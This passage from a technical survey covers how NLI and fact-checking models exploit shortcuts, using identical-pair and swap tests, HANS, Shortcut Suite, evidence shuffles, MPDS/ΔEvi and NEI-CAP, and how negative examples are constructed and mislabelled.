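The models had trained on these same sentences, though usually not paired with themselves, so unfamiliar sentences cannot explain the failures. Even the weakest model, cBiLSTM, made some use of the premise. A model that made no use of it and gave the three labels equally often would fail about two thirds of identical pairs.

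DAM scored best on identical pairs, but ESIM was more accurate and more consistent about contradictions. DAM aligns the words of the two sentences and, in its basic form, ignores word order, which makes identical pairs easy for it. The identical-pair test is therefore a poor way to rank models that mostly pass, though it can expose a serious fault.

These models learned from human labels. There appears to be no published identical-pair result for a model trained on heuristic labels, so it is unclear how often such models fail the test. A model that had learned to match subjects, as the toy dataset encourages, would presumably pass. The test would be more informative for a dataset like FiNE-Patents, where cues in the claim alone predict the label.

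FactCC would be unsuitable for these tests because Kryściński and colleagues trained it on closely similar examples, with unchanged sentences labelled consistent and negated ones labelled inconsistent. The evidence in training was the whole article rather than an exact copy of the sentence, but FactCC could still pass just by having learned the rules used to label its training data.

Goyal and Durrett's results suggested that success on such edits transfers poorly to real summaries. According to *Falsesum* (2022), later work found that FactCC does well only on easier cases, where summaries that copy heavily from the article tend to be consistent and more freely worded ones tend to be inconsistent. On such data, a model could do well by treating copied text as consistent.

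### Language models on mathematical sentences

de Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Math Natural Language Inference*, tried the identical-pair test on large language models. They took sentences from abstracts in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. For each of 31 sentences, three team members wrote one statement that it implies, one that it contradicts and one that it leaves open. Ten language models then labelled the resulting 279 pairs, with accuracies between 71% and 91%.

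A model answered "neutral" on one of 180 identical pairs, although a statement implies itself. Both sentences were "We do not include any guiding examples." The model identified them as identical but concluded that there was therefore no inference between them, so the failure clearly did not come from ignoring the premise. In a larger run, models made the same mistake on 3 of 2,312 pairs.

*NLI under the Microscope* (2025), which splits hypotheses into simple component facts, reports a related error. In one example, GPT-4o (2024) denied that a hypothesis implied one of its own components. Testing parts of a claim is somewhat harder than testing exact copies, because the model can't rely on the two texts being identical.

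De Paiva and colleagues also found that 49 of 495 contradictions were no longer contradictions when the two sentences were swapped. They give the total as 495 but also as five times 93, which is 465, so the rate could be either 9.9% or 10.5%.

In a third check, they replaced every premise with the same dummy sentence, "Right adjoints preserve limits". This statement from category theory is true but unrelated to the hypotheses, so the correct answer is "neutral". Four models nearly always gave that answer. This result is less impressive when compared with their scores on the original neutral pairs, where the premise was relevant but neither supported nor contradicted the hypothesis.

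| Model | Answered "neutral" on original neutral pairs | Answered "neutral" with the dummy premise |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 72.0% | 96.1% |
| Qwen2 | 65.6% | 99.2% |
| Mixtral | 57.0% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 | 68.8% | 99.6% |

The dummy premise test rules out heavy reliance on the hypothesis alone, since a model that ignored the premise would have given the same answers as before. It does not rule out subject matching. The models easily recognised an unrelated premise but were much worse at recognising a related one that was insufficient.

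The scoring may also have produced some of the "neutral" answers. In the main experiment, a script searched the first sentence of each reply for keywords and counted unclear replies as neutral. If the team used the same script here, it could have raised the dummy-premise scores a little. All the results come from single runs on one branch of mathematics, and the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the failure rates may not hold for current models.

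### Swapping the texts

Whether swapping the two texts should change the label depends on the relation between them. A contradiction must remain a contradiction, because two statements that cannot both be true conflict in either order. Implication usually works in only one direction. For example, "Two people are surfing in the ocean" implies "There are people outside", but not the reverse.

The surfing example also shows that swapping the sentences of a neutral pair can change its label. The premise "There are people outside" leaves open whether two people are surfing, but the swapped pair is an implication. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, describes a swap test in which accuracy should stay similar on neutral and contradictory pairs and fall on implied ones. For neutral pairs, this is only a rule of thumb. Minervini and Riedel used the strict rule that a neutral pair must not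 become a contradiction, and their three models broke it in 10% to 19% of cases.

BERT also did badly on this test. In *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019), when BERT judged a pair contradictory in one order, it gave an inconsistent answer in the other order about 60% of the time. An older type of network was about as consistent, and training on more labelled data helped. The rates from these studies are not directly comparable because they come from different sentences.

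If the two judgements are inconsistent, at least one is wrong, but the test can't identify which. Artefacts could partly explain the inconsistency. A model that has learned to treat "not" in the hypothesis as a sign of contradiction may give the word less weight when the swap moves it to the premise. Length may be another cue, since Minervini and Riedel noticed that their models tended to find that a longer sentence implied a shorter one. De Paiva and colleagues cite earlier work in which human annotators also labelled some contradictions differently in the two directions, more often than the language models did.

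### Removing the evidence

The empty-evidence test applies the idea of a partial-input baseline to an already trained model by giving it claims without evidence. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) reports this test for models trained on three datasets. On HoVer, whose claims require evidence from several Wikipedia articles, BERT failed to answer "not enough information" for 36% of the claims, and the related models RoBERTa and ALBERT failed for 23% and 14%. On the other two datasets, FEVER and VitaminC, the failure rate was below 4%.

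Models trained on FEVER with evidence almost never gave a verdict without it. This is surprising at first, because a BERT classifier trained on the claims alone had predicted most of the labels. The models trained with evidence may have learned to rely on it. They could also have learned that missing evidence means "not enough information", and still have used cues in the claim whenever some evidence was present.

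*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) warns that a model can solve easy "not enough information" cases by noticing that the evidence is absent, oddly formatted or about another topic. In harder cases, the evidence is relevant but incomplete, and a model that mistakes overlap with the claim for sufficient evidence may answer "supported". Passing the empty-evidence test is therefore only weak evidence that a model judges whether evidence supports a claim, although failing it is strong evidence of a problem.

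### HANS, CheckList and contrast sets

Researchers were making controlled changes to sentence pairs before large language models became common. The 2019 survey describes a study in which seven leading language inference models all failed to recognise simple differences in meaning when the words stayed the same. A model that counts shared words would fail in the same way.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) introduced HANS, a dataset that tests for three rules a model might use instead of judging implication. Its sentences come from 30 templates, and in every pair, all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise.

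| Suspected rule | Hypothesis | Premise that does not imply it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: a premise implies anything made from its words | The actor encouraged the lawyer. | The actor was encouraged by the lawyer. |
| Subsequence: a premise implies any run of consecutive words in it | The senators contacted the artists. | The authors in front of the senators contacted the artists. |
| Constituent: a premise implies any complete grammatical part of it | The student waited. | Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited. |

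The last two examples also show why the evidence in an identical-pair test must contain only the claim. The premise contains "The student waited" word for word but does not establish that the student waited.

Most models in the study failed HANS after training on MNLI, although they were in principle capable of handling its sentences. Adding 30,000 HANS-like examples, about 8% of the size of MNLI's training set, improved their results, which suggests that the original training data at least partly caused the failures. The added examples used the same templates as the test, so the higher HANS scores could reflect familiarity with the templates. But BERT also improved on a separate dataset, greatly on short examples and modestly on long ones.

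In 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues turned scattered tests of this kind into a general method called CheckList. A tester lists the abilities a model should have, such as handling negation, and writes up to three kinds of test for each. The first kind uses simple cases with known answers, such as the identical pair. The second makes changes that should not affect the output, and the third makes changes that should move it in a known direction. For example, Manino and colleagues describe a test in which adding positive sentences to a text should make its sentiment score more positive.

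To build contrast sets, which Gardner and colleagues proposed in the same year, experts slightly edit real test examples, usually so that the correct answer changes. Researchers can then count how often a model gets every version of an example right, as the combined score does for identical and negated copies. Hand-edited examples are closer than identical pairs to the inputs a model will receive in use, but each one takes an expert's time.

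### Shortcut Suite and later tests of language models

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) extended these tests to eight language models. Their Shortcut Suite includes 3,000 HANS examples for each of the three rules. In half of them, the first sentence implies the second. The table gives accuracy on that half and then on the other half, for four models that received only an instruction and the sentence pair.

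| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7% / 100.0% | 95.8% / 73.5% | 96.7% / 80.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 81.3% / 97.7% | 88.6% / 48.6% | 77.9% / 47.2% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 99.0% / 42.2% | 99.7% / 6.0% | 95.9% / 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 53.9% / 96.2% | 57.9% / 73.9% | 48.8% / 75.9% |

Scores must be reported separately for the half of the examples where the hypothesis follows from the premise and the half where it does not. LLaMA2-Chat-13B does very well on the first half but gets almost all the constituent examples in the second half wrong. With three worked examples in the prompt, ChatGLM3-6B scored 100% on every implied half and 0% on every non-implied half, so it must have answered "implied" every time. It would presumably also pass an identical-pair test in that condition.

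Such a result does not prove that the model follows the suspected rule. A model biased towards answering "implied" would produce the same pattern, and LLaMA2-Chat-13B did show that bias on ordinary examples. Mistral-7B had the opposite bias. A tester could check whether a model follows the rule or just favours "implied" by adding examples in which the sentences share few words.

Yuan and colleagues concluded that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts when they answer without written reasoning. Their LLaMA2 results support this only when the prompt contains worked examples. With them, accuracy on the non-implied constituent examples fell from 33.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 12.1% for the 13-billion and 1.6% for the 70-billion. Without worked examples, the accuracies were 25.4%, 0.8% and 34.9%, so the largest model did best.

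Asking a model to reason step by step often helped, but not always. It raised GPT-4's accuracy from 80.0% to 94.0% on the non-implied constituent examples, but lowered it from 73.5% to 61.3% on the non-implied subsequence examples.

Shortcut Suite also includes changes that should not affect the answer. One version adds a phrase such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis. GPT-4's accuracy dropped from 85.6% to 54.3%, and it predicted "contradicted" more often, which suggests that it was reacting to the negation. Part of the drop may have occurred because some of the added phrases, such as "and history never change", are not obviously true, so a careful reader might reasonably answer "neutral".

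Repeating phrases such as "red is red" five times around the sentences lowered GPT-4's accuracy to 67.4%, and rewriting the premises in biblical English lowered it to 70.0%. Neither result necessarily reveals a shortcut, because long repetitions can disrupt a model's predictions and an automatic rewrite can change the meaning. *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions* (2024) found that language inference models give inconsistent answers to sentences with the same meaning.

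All eight models in Shortcut Suite are several generations old, so their scores are little evidence of how the best current models perform. But smaller models still make similar mistakes. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) trained a verifier with one billion parameters and sorted its errors. The main errors included accepting a claim because its words overlapped with the evidence and misreading negation or time. The verifier also wrongly rejected claims because the evidence did not spell out every part.

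Newer tests also change information about the evidence. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) presents a test for fact-checking models that see a reliability label beside each source. The test swaps the "high" and "low" labels and leaves every text and source name unchanged. Models can legitimately consider reliability, so their answers should sometimes change. The tester has to work out the expected change for each set of evidence.

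### How many items a test needs

A model that makes no mistakes on a mutation test may still fail occasionally. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the test contains $n$ independent items, the probability of seeing no failures is

$$(1-p)^n .$$

Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

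With 300 items the limit is about 1%. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300. The approximation $3/n$ is called the rule of three.

| Items, with no failures | Failure rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A small test is enough to catch a serious fault. The claim-only patent model would fail 39.7% of identical pairs, so its chance of passing ten of ten is $0.603^{10}$, or about 0.6%. A tester needs hundreds or thousands of pairs only if the goal is to show that failures are rare.

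When a test does produce failures, the same reasoning gives an upper limit on the true failure rate. In the mathematics study, one failure in 180 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.6%, and three in 2,312 with a rate of up to about 0.3%. The result from the smaller run is too imprecise to show that the models did worse there than in the larger one.

These limits assume that the items are independent and represent the inputs of interest. Items made from one template tend to succeed or fail together, so 3,000 examples from 30 templates may contain little more information than 30 separate items. Reusing inputs across many pairs creates the same problem. Manino and colleagues formed more than 112 million pairs from 10,605 film reviews. One review produced violations in 26.9% of its tests, while some others produced none. The number of different reviews is a better guide to the precision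 of such a test than the number of pairs.

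## Replacing the evidence and changing how negatives are built

An evidence shuffle compares a model's accuracy on a whole dataset before and after shuffling the passages among the claims, so the tester does not have to work out a new answer for every pair. But a drop in accuracy can be hard to interpret, because its size depends on the new passages and on how the dataset's builders made their negative examples.

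### MPDS and ΔEvi

Shao (2026), in *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, proposed an audit that reports two numbers for a dataset with heuristic labels. One concerns metadata, meaning simple descriptions of an item such as the type of question or the type of answer it expects. A minimal predictor gives each item the most common label among items with the same metadata. Dividing its accuracy by that of the full system gives the Metadata Prior Dominance Score:

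$$\text{MPDS} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{meta}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}}} .$$

The other number is the accuracy that the full system loses under an evidence shuffle:

$$\Delta\text{Evi} = \text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{shuf}} .$$

The shuffled accuracy, $\text{Acc}_{\text{shuf}}$, is an average over several shuffles. Shao used eight and recommended at least 20 for regular use. The audit starts with a model that needs little compute and only assigns weights to words. If ΔEvi is near zero, the tester repeats the measurement with stronger models before drawing a conclusion.

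Shao built a synthetic version of HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, to show that the two measures can lead to different conclusions. MPDS was 0.643, which looks moderately reassuring because the listed metadata did not fully predict the labels. But ΔEvi was 0, so the evidence made no difference to the score.

MPDS is also hard to interpret because it mixes the strength of the metadata with the difficulty of the task. It equals 1 if both accuracies are 50%, and also if both are 80%. A corrected version subtracts the share of the most common label, $c$, from each accuracy:

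$$\text{MPDS}_{+} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{meta}} - c}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - c} .$$

The corrected score for synthetic HotpotQA is only 0.03. Both scores would result, for example, from a full accuracy of 100%, a metadata accuracy of 64.3% and a most common label that covers 63.2% of the items. In that case, using the metadata is barely more accurate than always guessing that label, so a tester who looked only at the corrected score would be falsely reassured, even more than by the uncorrected one.

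Results on three datasets that were not built as counterexamples show why the strength of the model matters.

| Dataset | ΔEvi, word-weighting model | ΔEvi, pretrained transformers |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −0.01 | 0.26 to 0.37 |
| FEVER | 0.13 | 0.63 to 0.68 |
| HotpotQA with reconstructed labels | near 0 | at most 0.002 |

On SNLI, the simple model's result was misleading. The model adds up a separate weight for each word, so it cannot easily tell whether a premise and a hypothesis match, and an SNLI premise alone is little help in predicting the label. SciBERT, a transformer pretrained on scientific text, reached only 33.7% from the premise alone, which is chance level, and 59.8% from the hypothesis alone. The transformers' scores dropped under the shuffle, which shows that they also used the premise, even though one text alone predicts many of the labels, as in FEVER.

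The result on the reconstructed HotpotQA is harder to interpret because 578 of the 600 test items have the same label. The labels come from a rule based on question type, answer type and the number of supporting facts. Always predicting the most common label gives 96.3% accuracy, and a model that saw only the question reached 97.5%. A ΔEvi near zero could mean that the labels do not depend on the evidence, or just that the models learned to predict the most common label. Shao treats the result as a warning rather than proof of independence.

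Shao also tried to repair the synthetic HotpotQA by deleting items whose metadata made them risky. Removing the largest risky group made the model lose more accuracy than before when the mix of answer types changed. The rule that created the shortcut had also labelled the remaining items, so the shortcut was still there after the deletion.

Shao found no natural dataset in which metadata looks harmless but the evidence has no effect, so that case remains hypothetical. The metadata features are chosen by hand, so MPDS can miss a combination that nobody listed. ΔEvi tests only whether it matters which passage a claim receives, not whether the model reasons well about that passage.

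### Subject matching under a shuffle

The toy dataset shows how much that last limit matters. The subject-matching model never judges support, yet it agrees with all 1,000 heuristic labels. After a shuffle, nearly every claim has a passage about another subject, so the model answers "not supported" throughout. This matches only the 500 labels that were already "not supported", so its accuracy falls from 100% to 50% and ΔEvi is 0.5.

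A smaller change to the evidence distinguishes the models. Suppose a tester keeps the 500 unrelated pairs unchanged and replaces the passage for each of the other 500 claims with one that is on the same subject but does not support the claim. The table compares three models, including the one from the mutation tests that answers "supported" whenever the claim contains a year.

| Model | Original pairs | After a random shuffle | After same-subject replacement |
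|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Subject matching | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Judges support perfectly | 90% | 50% | 50% |

All figures measure agreement with the original heuristic labels. Shuffling the evidence exposes the claim-only model, but subject matching gets a larger ΔEvi (0.5) than perfect judgement (0.4), because the perfect judge already disagrees with 100 wrong labels before the shuffle. When the evidence is replaced with other evidence about the same subject, agreement doesn't fall for subject matching but still falls by 40 points for the perfect judge.

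A cue in the passage alone would also produce a large ΔEvi. If the passages labelled "supported" all came from newspapers and the others from encyclopaedias, a model that relied on newspaper style would fall from 100% to about 50% when the passages were swapped. This may partly explain why a model that only weighs words had a ΔEvi of 0.13 on FEVER.

The transformers' high scores on FEVER are also consistent with subject matching. In every shuffle, one of Shao's models gave no verdict on at least 1,980 of 2,000 claims, as a subject matcher would.

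Prompted language models also usually give no verdict when the evidence is unrelated to the claim. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) used 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that fact-checkers have investigated. When the researchers removed the annotated evidence and left only passages written for other claims, the systems still gave a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. They do not count all of these verdicts as errors, because a model may have memorised the answer.

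Memory also makes the size of the drop harder to interpret. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8 judged 63 AVeriTeC claims with the same prompt under three evidence conditions. Its accuracy was 87.3% with the annotated evidence, 81.0% with no evidence and 38.1% with passages from a simple word-based search. Replacing good evidence with poor evidence lowered accuracy by 49 points, while removing it lowered accuracy by only six points, or four claims. The large drop shows that the passages influenced the answers, but not that the model needed the right passages to answer correctly. On a second set, of 55 climate claims, the search results lowered accuracy by only 11 points.

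### Five ways to build "not enough information"

The negatives a model trains on partly determine whether it learns to match subjects or to judge support. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* introduces NEI-CAP, a protocol that records how each "not enough information" (NEI) example was made and reports results separately for each method. The main experiments use SciFact, with five families of NEI evidence. The examples below apply these families to the claim that the Arlen bridge opened in 1931.

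| Family | How the evidence is chosen | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | A fixed marker or an empty field | "No evidence." |
| Random | A passage from an unrelated document | "Barn owls hunt mainly at night." |
| Position-biased | An uninformative sentence from a predictable place | The opening sentence of an article |
| Near miss | A search result that shares many words with the claim but does not settle it | "The Arlen bridge reopened after repairs in 1958." |
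| Cited but uninformative | Text from a document cited for the claim, without the part that settles it | "The Arlen bridge has two lanes and a footpath." |

Near misses and cited but uninformative passages are hard negatives. The researchers trained a separate copy of DeBERTa, a pretrained model similar to BERT, with each of the five families and tested every copy on all of them. The test sets differed only in their NEI evidence, and each had 76 supported claims, 40 refuted claims and 61 NEI claims. The scores are F1 for the NEI label, averaged over three training runs.

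| Trained on | Placeholder | Position-biased | Random | Near miss | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Position-biased | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.294 |
| Near miss | 0.725 | 0.652 | 0.676 | 0.675 | 0.561 |
| Cited | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.508 | 0.578 |

A developer who trained and tested a model on placeholders would see a perfect score, but the same model never recognised a hard negative. This drop from 1.000 to 0.000 recurred in all 15 runs of a larger check with three pretrained models. The models learned more from random negatives, which the toy dataset also uses, but their scores on hard negatives were still less than half the matched score.

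Shuffling the evidence would expose the model trained on placeholders, because it keeps giving verdicts when the evidence is unrelated. The model trained on random negatives would pass this test, because it recognises unrelated evidence almost perfectly.

Wrong test labels could have caused some of these failures, since a search result chosen as a near miss may actually settle the claim. Two annotators therefore checked hard candidates by hand. After the researchers excluded claims that overlapped with the training data, 54 confirmed hard negatives remained for testing.

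| Trained on | Recognised as NEI | Called supported | Called refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 0.691 | 0.142 | 0.167 |
| Cited | 0.679 | 0.074 | 0.247 |
| Random | 0.216 | 0.574 | 0.210 |
| Placeholder | 0.000 | 0.870 | 0.130 |
| Position-biased | 0.000 | 0.907 | 0.093 |

The model trained on placeholders recognised 0 of the 54. With so few examples, its true rate could still be as high as 6.6%, but that is far below the 59% to 79% range for near-miss training. It gave NEI an average probability of only 0.013 and wrongly labelled most of the examples as supported.

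The better results need careful interpretation, because a model can recognise more NEI cases by giving that answer too often. The mean F1 for "supported" and "refuted", calculated from the published averages, is about 0.46 for near-miss training and 0.29 for cited training, each on its own test set, compared with 0.53 for placeholder training. The models trained on hard negatives had become more likely to answer NEI but had not learned the whole task.

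### When short evidence is the cue

Results on a further test set of 114 human-checked NEI examples appear to contradict these. The evidence in each example comes from the same document as the passage that settles the claim. DeBERTa classified 89.8% of the examples correctly when trained on placeholders, 100% when trained on position-biased evidence, and only 66.1% when trained on near misses.

Length probably explains the reversal. Placeholders averaged two tokens (words or parts of words) and the same-document passages averaged 24, while the hard negatives in the earlier test averaged 217. A model that had learned to treat short evidence as insufficient would succeed on the same-document set and fail on the hard negatives. Simple features such as length and word overlap were enough to tell the two sets apart 99.7% of the time.

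The cue differed between models. When trained on placeholders, SciBERT recognised none of the same-document examples and RoBERTa recognised about half, so SciBERT may have learned something closer to the exact marker.

Testing each claim with both sufficient and insufficient evidence exposes the shortcut. SciBERT trained on position-biased evidence labelled every insufficient passage correctly, but it was right only 0.6% of the time when the same claims came with evidence that settled them. It predicted NEI for almost everything, so it would have scored 100% on a test made only of human-checked hard negatives.

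### Fine-tuning a language model on easy negatives

Qwen2.5-7B, an instruction-tuned language model, already performed well on hard negatives before any training on this task. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 831 examples, 294 of them NEI. They changed only the evidence in those 294 and ran each version five times.

| NEI evidence in fine-tuning | F1 on placeholders | F1 on hard negatives | Human-checked cases recognised | F1 for "refuted" |
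|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.847 | 0.793 | 0.963 | 0.532 |
| Placeholders | 1.000 | 0.054 | 0.011 | 0.645 |
| Both hard families | 0.920 | 0.834 | 0.900 | 0.784 |
| All five families | 0.955 | 0.817 | 0.856 | 0.795 |

Fewer than 300 badly built negatives removed an ability the model already had. Similarly, in the agent-log experiment, Qwen3-8B relied heavily on a cue only after fine-tuning.

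The untrained model's recall of 0.963 on the human-checked cases overstates its ability, because it answered NEI 45.3% of the time when the true share was 34.5%. Its recall therefore exceeds that of the versions trained on hard or mixed negatives, although those versions distinguished the three labels better. On 114 claims, each paired once with sufficient and once with insufficient evidence, the untrained model got both answers right 53.5% of the time, compared with 12.6% after training on placeholders and about 65% after training on hard or mixed negatives.

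The result covers one language model. The researchers had planned to include Llama-3.1-8B but did not fine-tune it, because its answers depended too much on the order of the labels in the prompt.

Mixing families also helped DeBERTa. It recognised 17.8% of the human-checked hard negatives when trained on the three easy families, 77.0% when trained on the two hard families, and 91.5% when trained on all five. Oddly, adding easy negatives helped with hard ones. The DeBERTa mixtures may simply have contained more examples, since the five-family mixture had no such advantage in the Qwen experiment, where the amount of data was equal. Even the best DeBERTa mixture scored lower on hard negatives (0.80) than on easy ones (0.90).

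Smaller checks on Wikipedia claims gave similar results. On FEVER, a simple word-based model trained on placeholders scored 1.000 on placeholders and 0.000 on near misses. On HoVer, a model trained on placeholders had an F1 of 0.000 when the evidence lacked one of the facts that a claim requires. Training on such incomplete evidence raised F1 to 0.835. Nobody checked the HoVer examples by hand, so the remaining evidence may still have been enough to support some of the claims.

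### Training with no negatives, or with evidence removed

Leaving out negatives altogether causes a different failure. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge FEVER claims and cite the sentences they relied on. They then deleted those sentences and asked again, up to four times. All the claims were originally supported or refuted, so a model that depends on its evidence should switch to "not enough information" once the evidence is gone.

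| Model | Initial accuracy | Share of that accuracy left after one deletion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 87.2% | 45% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, prompted | 80.8% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 83.1% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned with evidence-removed negatives | 95.7% | 1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning gave the highest accuracy, and the model's verdicts barely changed after the deletion. Deng and colleagues attribute this to knowledge stored in the model, but a simpler explanation probably accounts for much of it. Their fine-tuning data left out FEVER's NEI claims, so it contained no examples in which "not enough information" was correct. Keeping a verdict after one deletion is also not always a mistake, because another sentence in the document may support the same claim.

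The last row shows results for REAL, a method that trains on each claim twice, once with the full document and the original label, and once with the annotated evidence removed and the label "not enough information". The near-perfect result is a matched score of the kind NEI-CAP warns about, because the test removes evidence in much the same way as the training data did. The behaviour carried over to three other datasets, where at most 8% of the initial accuracy remained after one deletion, but the evidence was again removed in the same way. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, REAL lowered initial accuracy by half a point on FEVER and almost ten points on Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about climate change.

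### Evidence about something else

Models trained for language inference can have the opposite weakness to the toy dataset's subject matcher. SNLI's annotators assumed that a caption and its hypothesis described the same situation. In one pair, the premise describes a black race car starting up in front of a crowd, and the hypothesis describes a man driving down a lonely road. All five annotators labelled the pair a contradiction, which is correct only if both sentences describe the same situation.

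In *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) call this assumption reference determinacy and study what happens when it fails. They took claims from FEVER and VitaminC, retrieved Wikipedia passages and ran a RoBERTa inference model on each sentence. They then sampled 1,143 pairs in which the model had predicted entailment or contradiction for a sentence from outside the correct page, and labelled them by hand. The resulting benchmark, RefNLI, has 905 neutral pairs, 66 contradictions, 37 entailments and 135 pairs in which it is unclear whether the two texts refer to the same thing.

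In one neutral pair, the claim is that Wales has a large region rich in coal deposits, and the evidence mentions prospective deposits of rare-earth elements in an unnamed place. RoBERTa predicted a contradiction, but the label should be neutral wherever the place is, because coal is not a rare-earth element.

Chen and colleagues then trained another model, T5-large, on different inference datasets and tested it on RefNLI.

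| Model | Neutral pairs recognised | Predicted contradictions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on SNLI | 22.0% | 8.4% |
| T5, trained on MNLI | 42.2% | 10.9% |
| T5, trained on VitaminC | 67.4% | 19.6% |
| T5, trained on five datasets | 53.9% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, eight examples in the prompt | 90.5% | 36.8% |

These figures exaggerate how often inference models fail in ordinary use, because RefNLI consists of pairs on which a similar model had already given a verdict. This selection also favours Gemini, which was trained on different data. The differences among the T5 models are more informative, and they fit the explanation that training on captions prepares a model poorly for unrelated text.

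*Trustworthy RAG* (2026) reports the same behaviour in a widely available inference model trained on MNLI. The model gave a contradiction probability of about 0.99 to both real contradictions and unrelated text. The system's designers therefore stopped using contradiction scores as a sign that a document contradicted an answer.

If the evidence were shuffled, such a model's accuracy would fall, giving a good ΔEvi, but many of its new answers would be "contradicted" where "neutral" was correct. The answers a model gives after the shuffle are therefore more informative than its accuracy alone.

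As a partial repair, Chen and colleagues removed entailments and contradictions in which shared words made up at most 15% of the pair's distinct words (a Jaccard similarity of 0.15), reasoning that these labels were the most likely to depend on the assumption. They also rebalanced the labels. T5 trained on the five datasets then recognised 69.1% of the neutral pairs, up from 53.9%, but its recall on real contradictions fell from 92.4% to 84.8%. The model may also learn a new shortcut from the filtered data, because low overlap now occurs only in neutral examples.

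### Wrong labels among hard negatives

Hard negatives need closer checking than random ones, since a passage that nearly supports a claim is easy to confuse with one that does. In the NEI-CAP audit, 27 of 250 hard candidates (10.8%) were not valid negatives, because the evidence either supported the claim (5.6%) or refuted it (5.2%). The annotators agreed well on whether a candidate was valid (kappa 0.74), but much less on the kind of insufficiency (kappa 0.36).

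Search engines are also trained on hard negatives, and their training sets have the same problem. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, used GPT-4o-mini to look for passages wrongly marked as irrelevant, then GPT-4o to recheck the ones it flagged. In FEVER, 3,577 of 29,096 training claims (12.3%) had at least one such passage. Each claim comes with 20 hard negatives, so the share of passages with a wrong label is much smaller, probably around 1%. In other datasets, the share of queries affected ranged from about 3% to more than half.

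These estimates depend on the judge. GPT-4o cleared more than half of the FEVER claims that the smaller model had flagged, but it agreed only modestly with human assessors on 670 pairs (kappa 0.39). For a question about which of two titles is a food magazine, it accepted a passage about a third magazine. Relevance is also a looser standard than support. One passage flagged for the claim that Prince Charles is patron of numerous organisations was about a charity he had founded, which is relevant to the claim but doesn't establish it.

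Relabelling the flagged passages as relevant improved average search results over 16 test collections. On a standard ranking score from 0 to 1, one model rose from 0.508 to 0.515 and another from 0.504 to 0.518. On FEVER itself, the first model got slightly worse and the second slightly better. Relabelling worked better than deleting the flagged passages, which gave averages of 0.511 and 0.502.

A weaker model can add new labelling errors. *ARHN* (2026) relabels hard negatives with open-weight models. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 changed an average of 3.1 negatives per query to positives, while the 32-billion-parameter version changed 1.6. The smaller model's changes sometimes made the training data worse, probably because it labelled passages as positive when they were only partly relevant.

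A related problem is that FEVER's annotators marked enough evidence to settle a claim, but not necessarily all of it. Deleting only the marked sentences can therefore produce an example that is labelled "not enough information" but still contains support for the claim. For REAL, Deng and colleagues had three language models search for further evidence and deleted whatever a majority found. This improved verdict accuracy on three of their four test sets, by 1.4 to 5.5 points, and lowered it by 2.5 points on Climate-FEVER.

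Hard negatives can be worth including despite such errors. Suppose we add 500 pairs to the toy dataset in which the passage shares the claim's subject and the heuristic labels the pair "not supported". Suppose also that 5.6% of these passages actually support their claims, as in the NEI-CAP audit.

| Decision rule | 500 cited | 500 unrelated | 500 hard negatives | Agreement with heuristic labels |
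|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject means supported | 500 | 500 | 0 | 66.7% |
| Judge support perfectly | 400 | 500 | 472 | 91.5% |

In the original dataset, the shortcut matched more labels than perfect judgement did. With the hard negatives added, perfect judgement matches far more labels than the shortcut does, even though 28 of the new labels are wrong. This advantage holds only if the new passages don't introduce another easy cue. For example, if they were all much shorter than the cited passages, a rule that combined subject with length could again match every label.

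## Training experiments in which the cue is known

A drop in accuracy on natural data usually has several possible explanations, because nobody knows every cue in the data or how closely each one follows the label. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a cue before training. They can also neutralise a cue, or break its link with the label, and compare models or scores with and without it. In both cases, they know which examples carry the cue and which label it favours. If they then reverse the cue in the test data and change nothing else, the loss of accuracy measures how much the model relies on it.

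### Frequency and reliability

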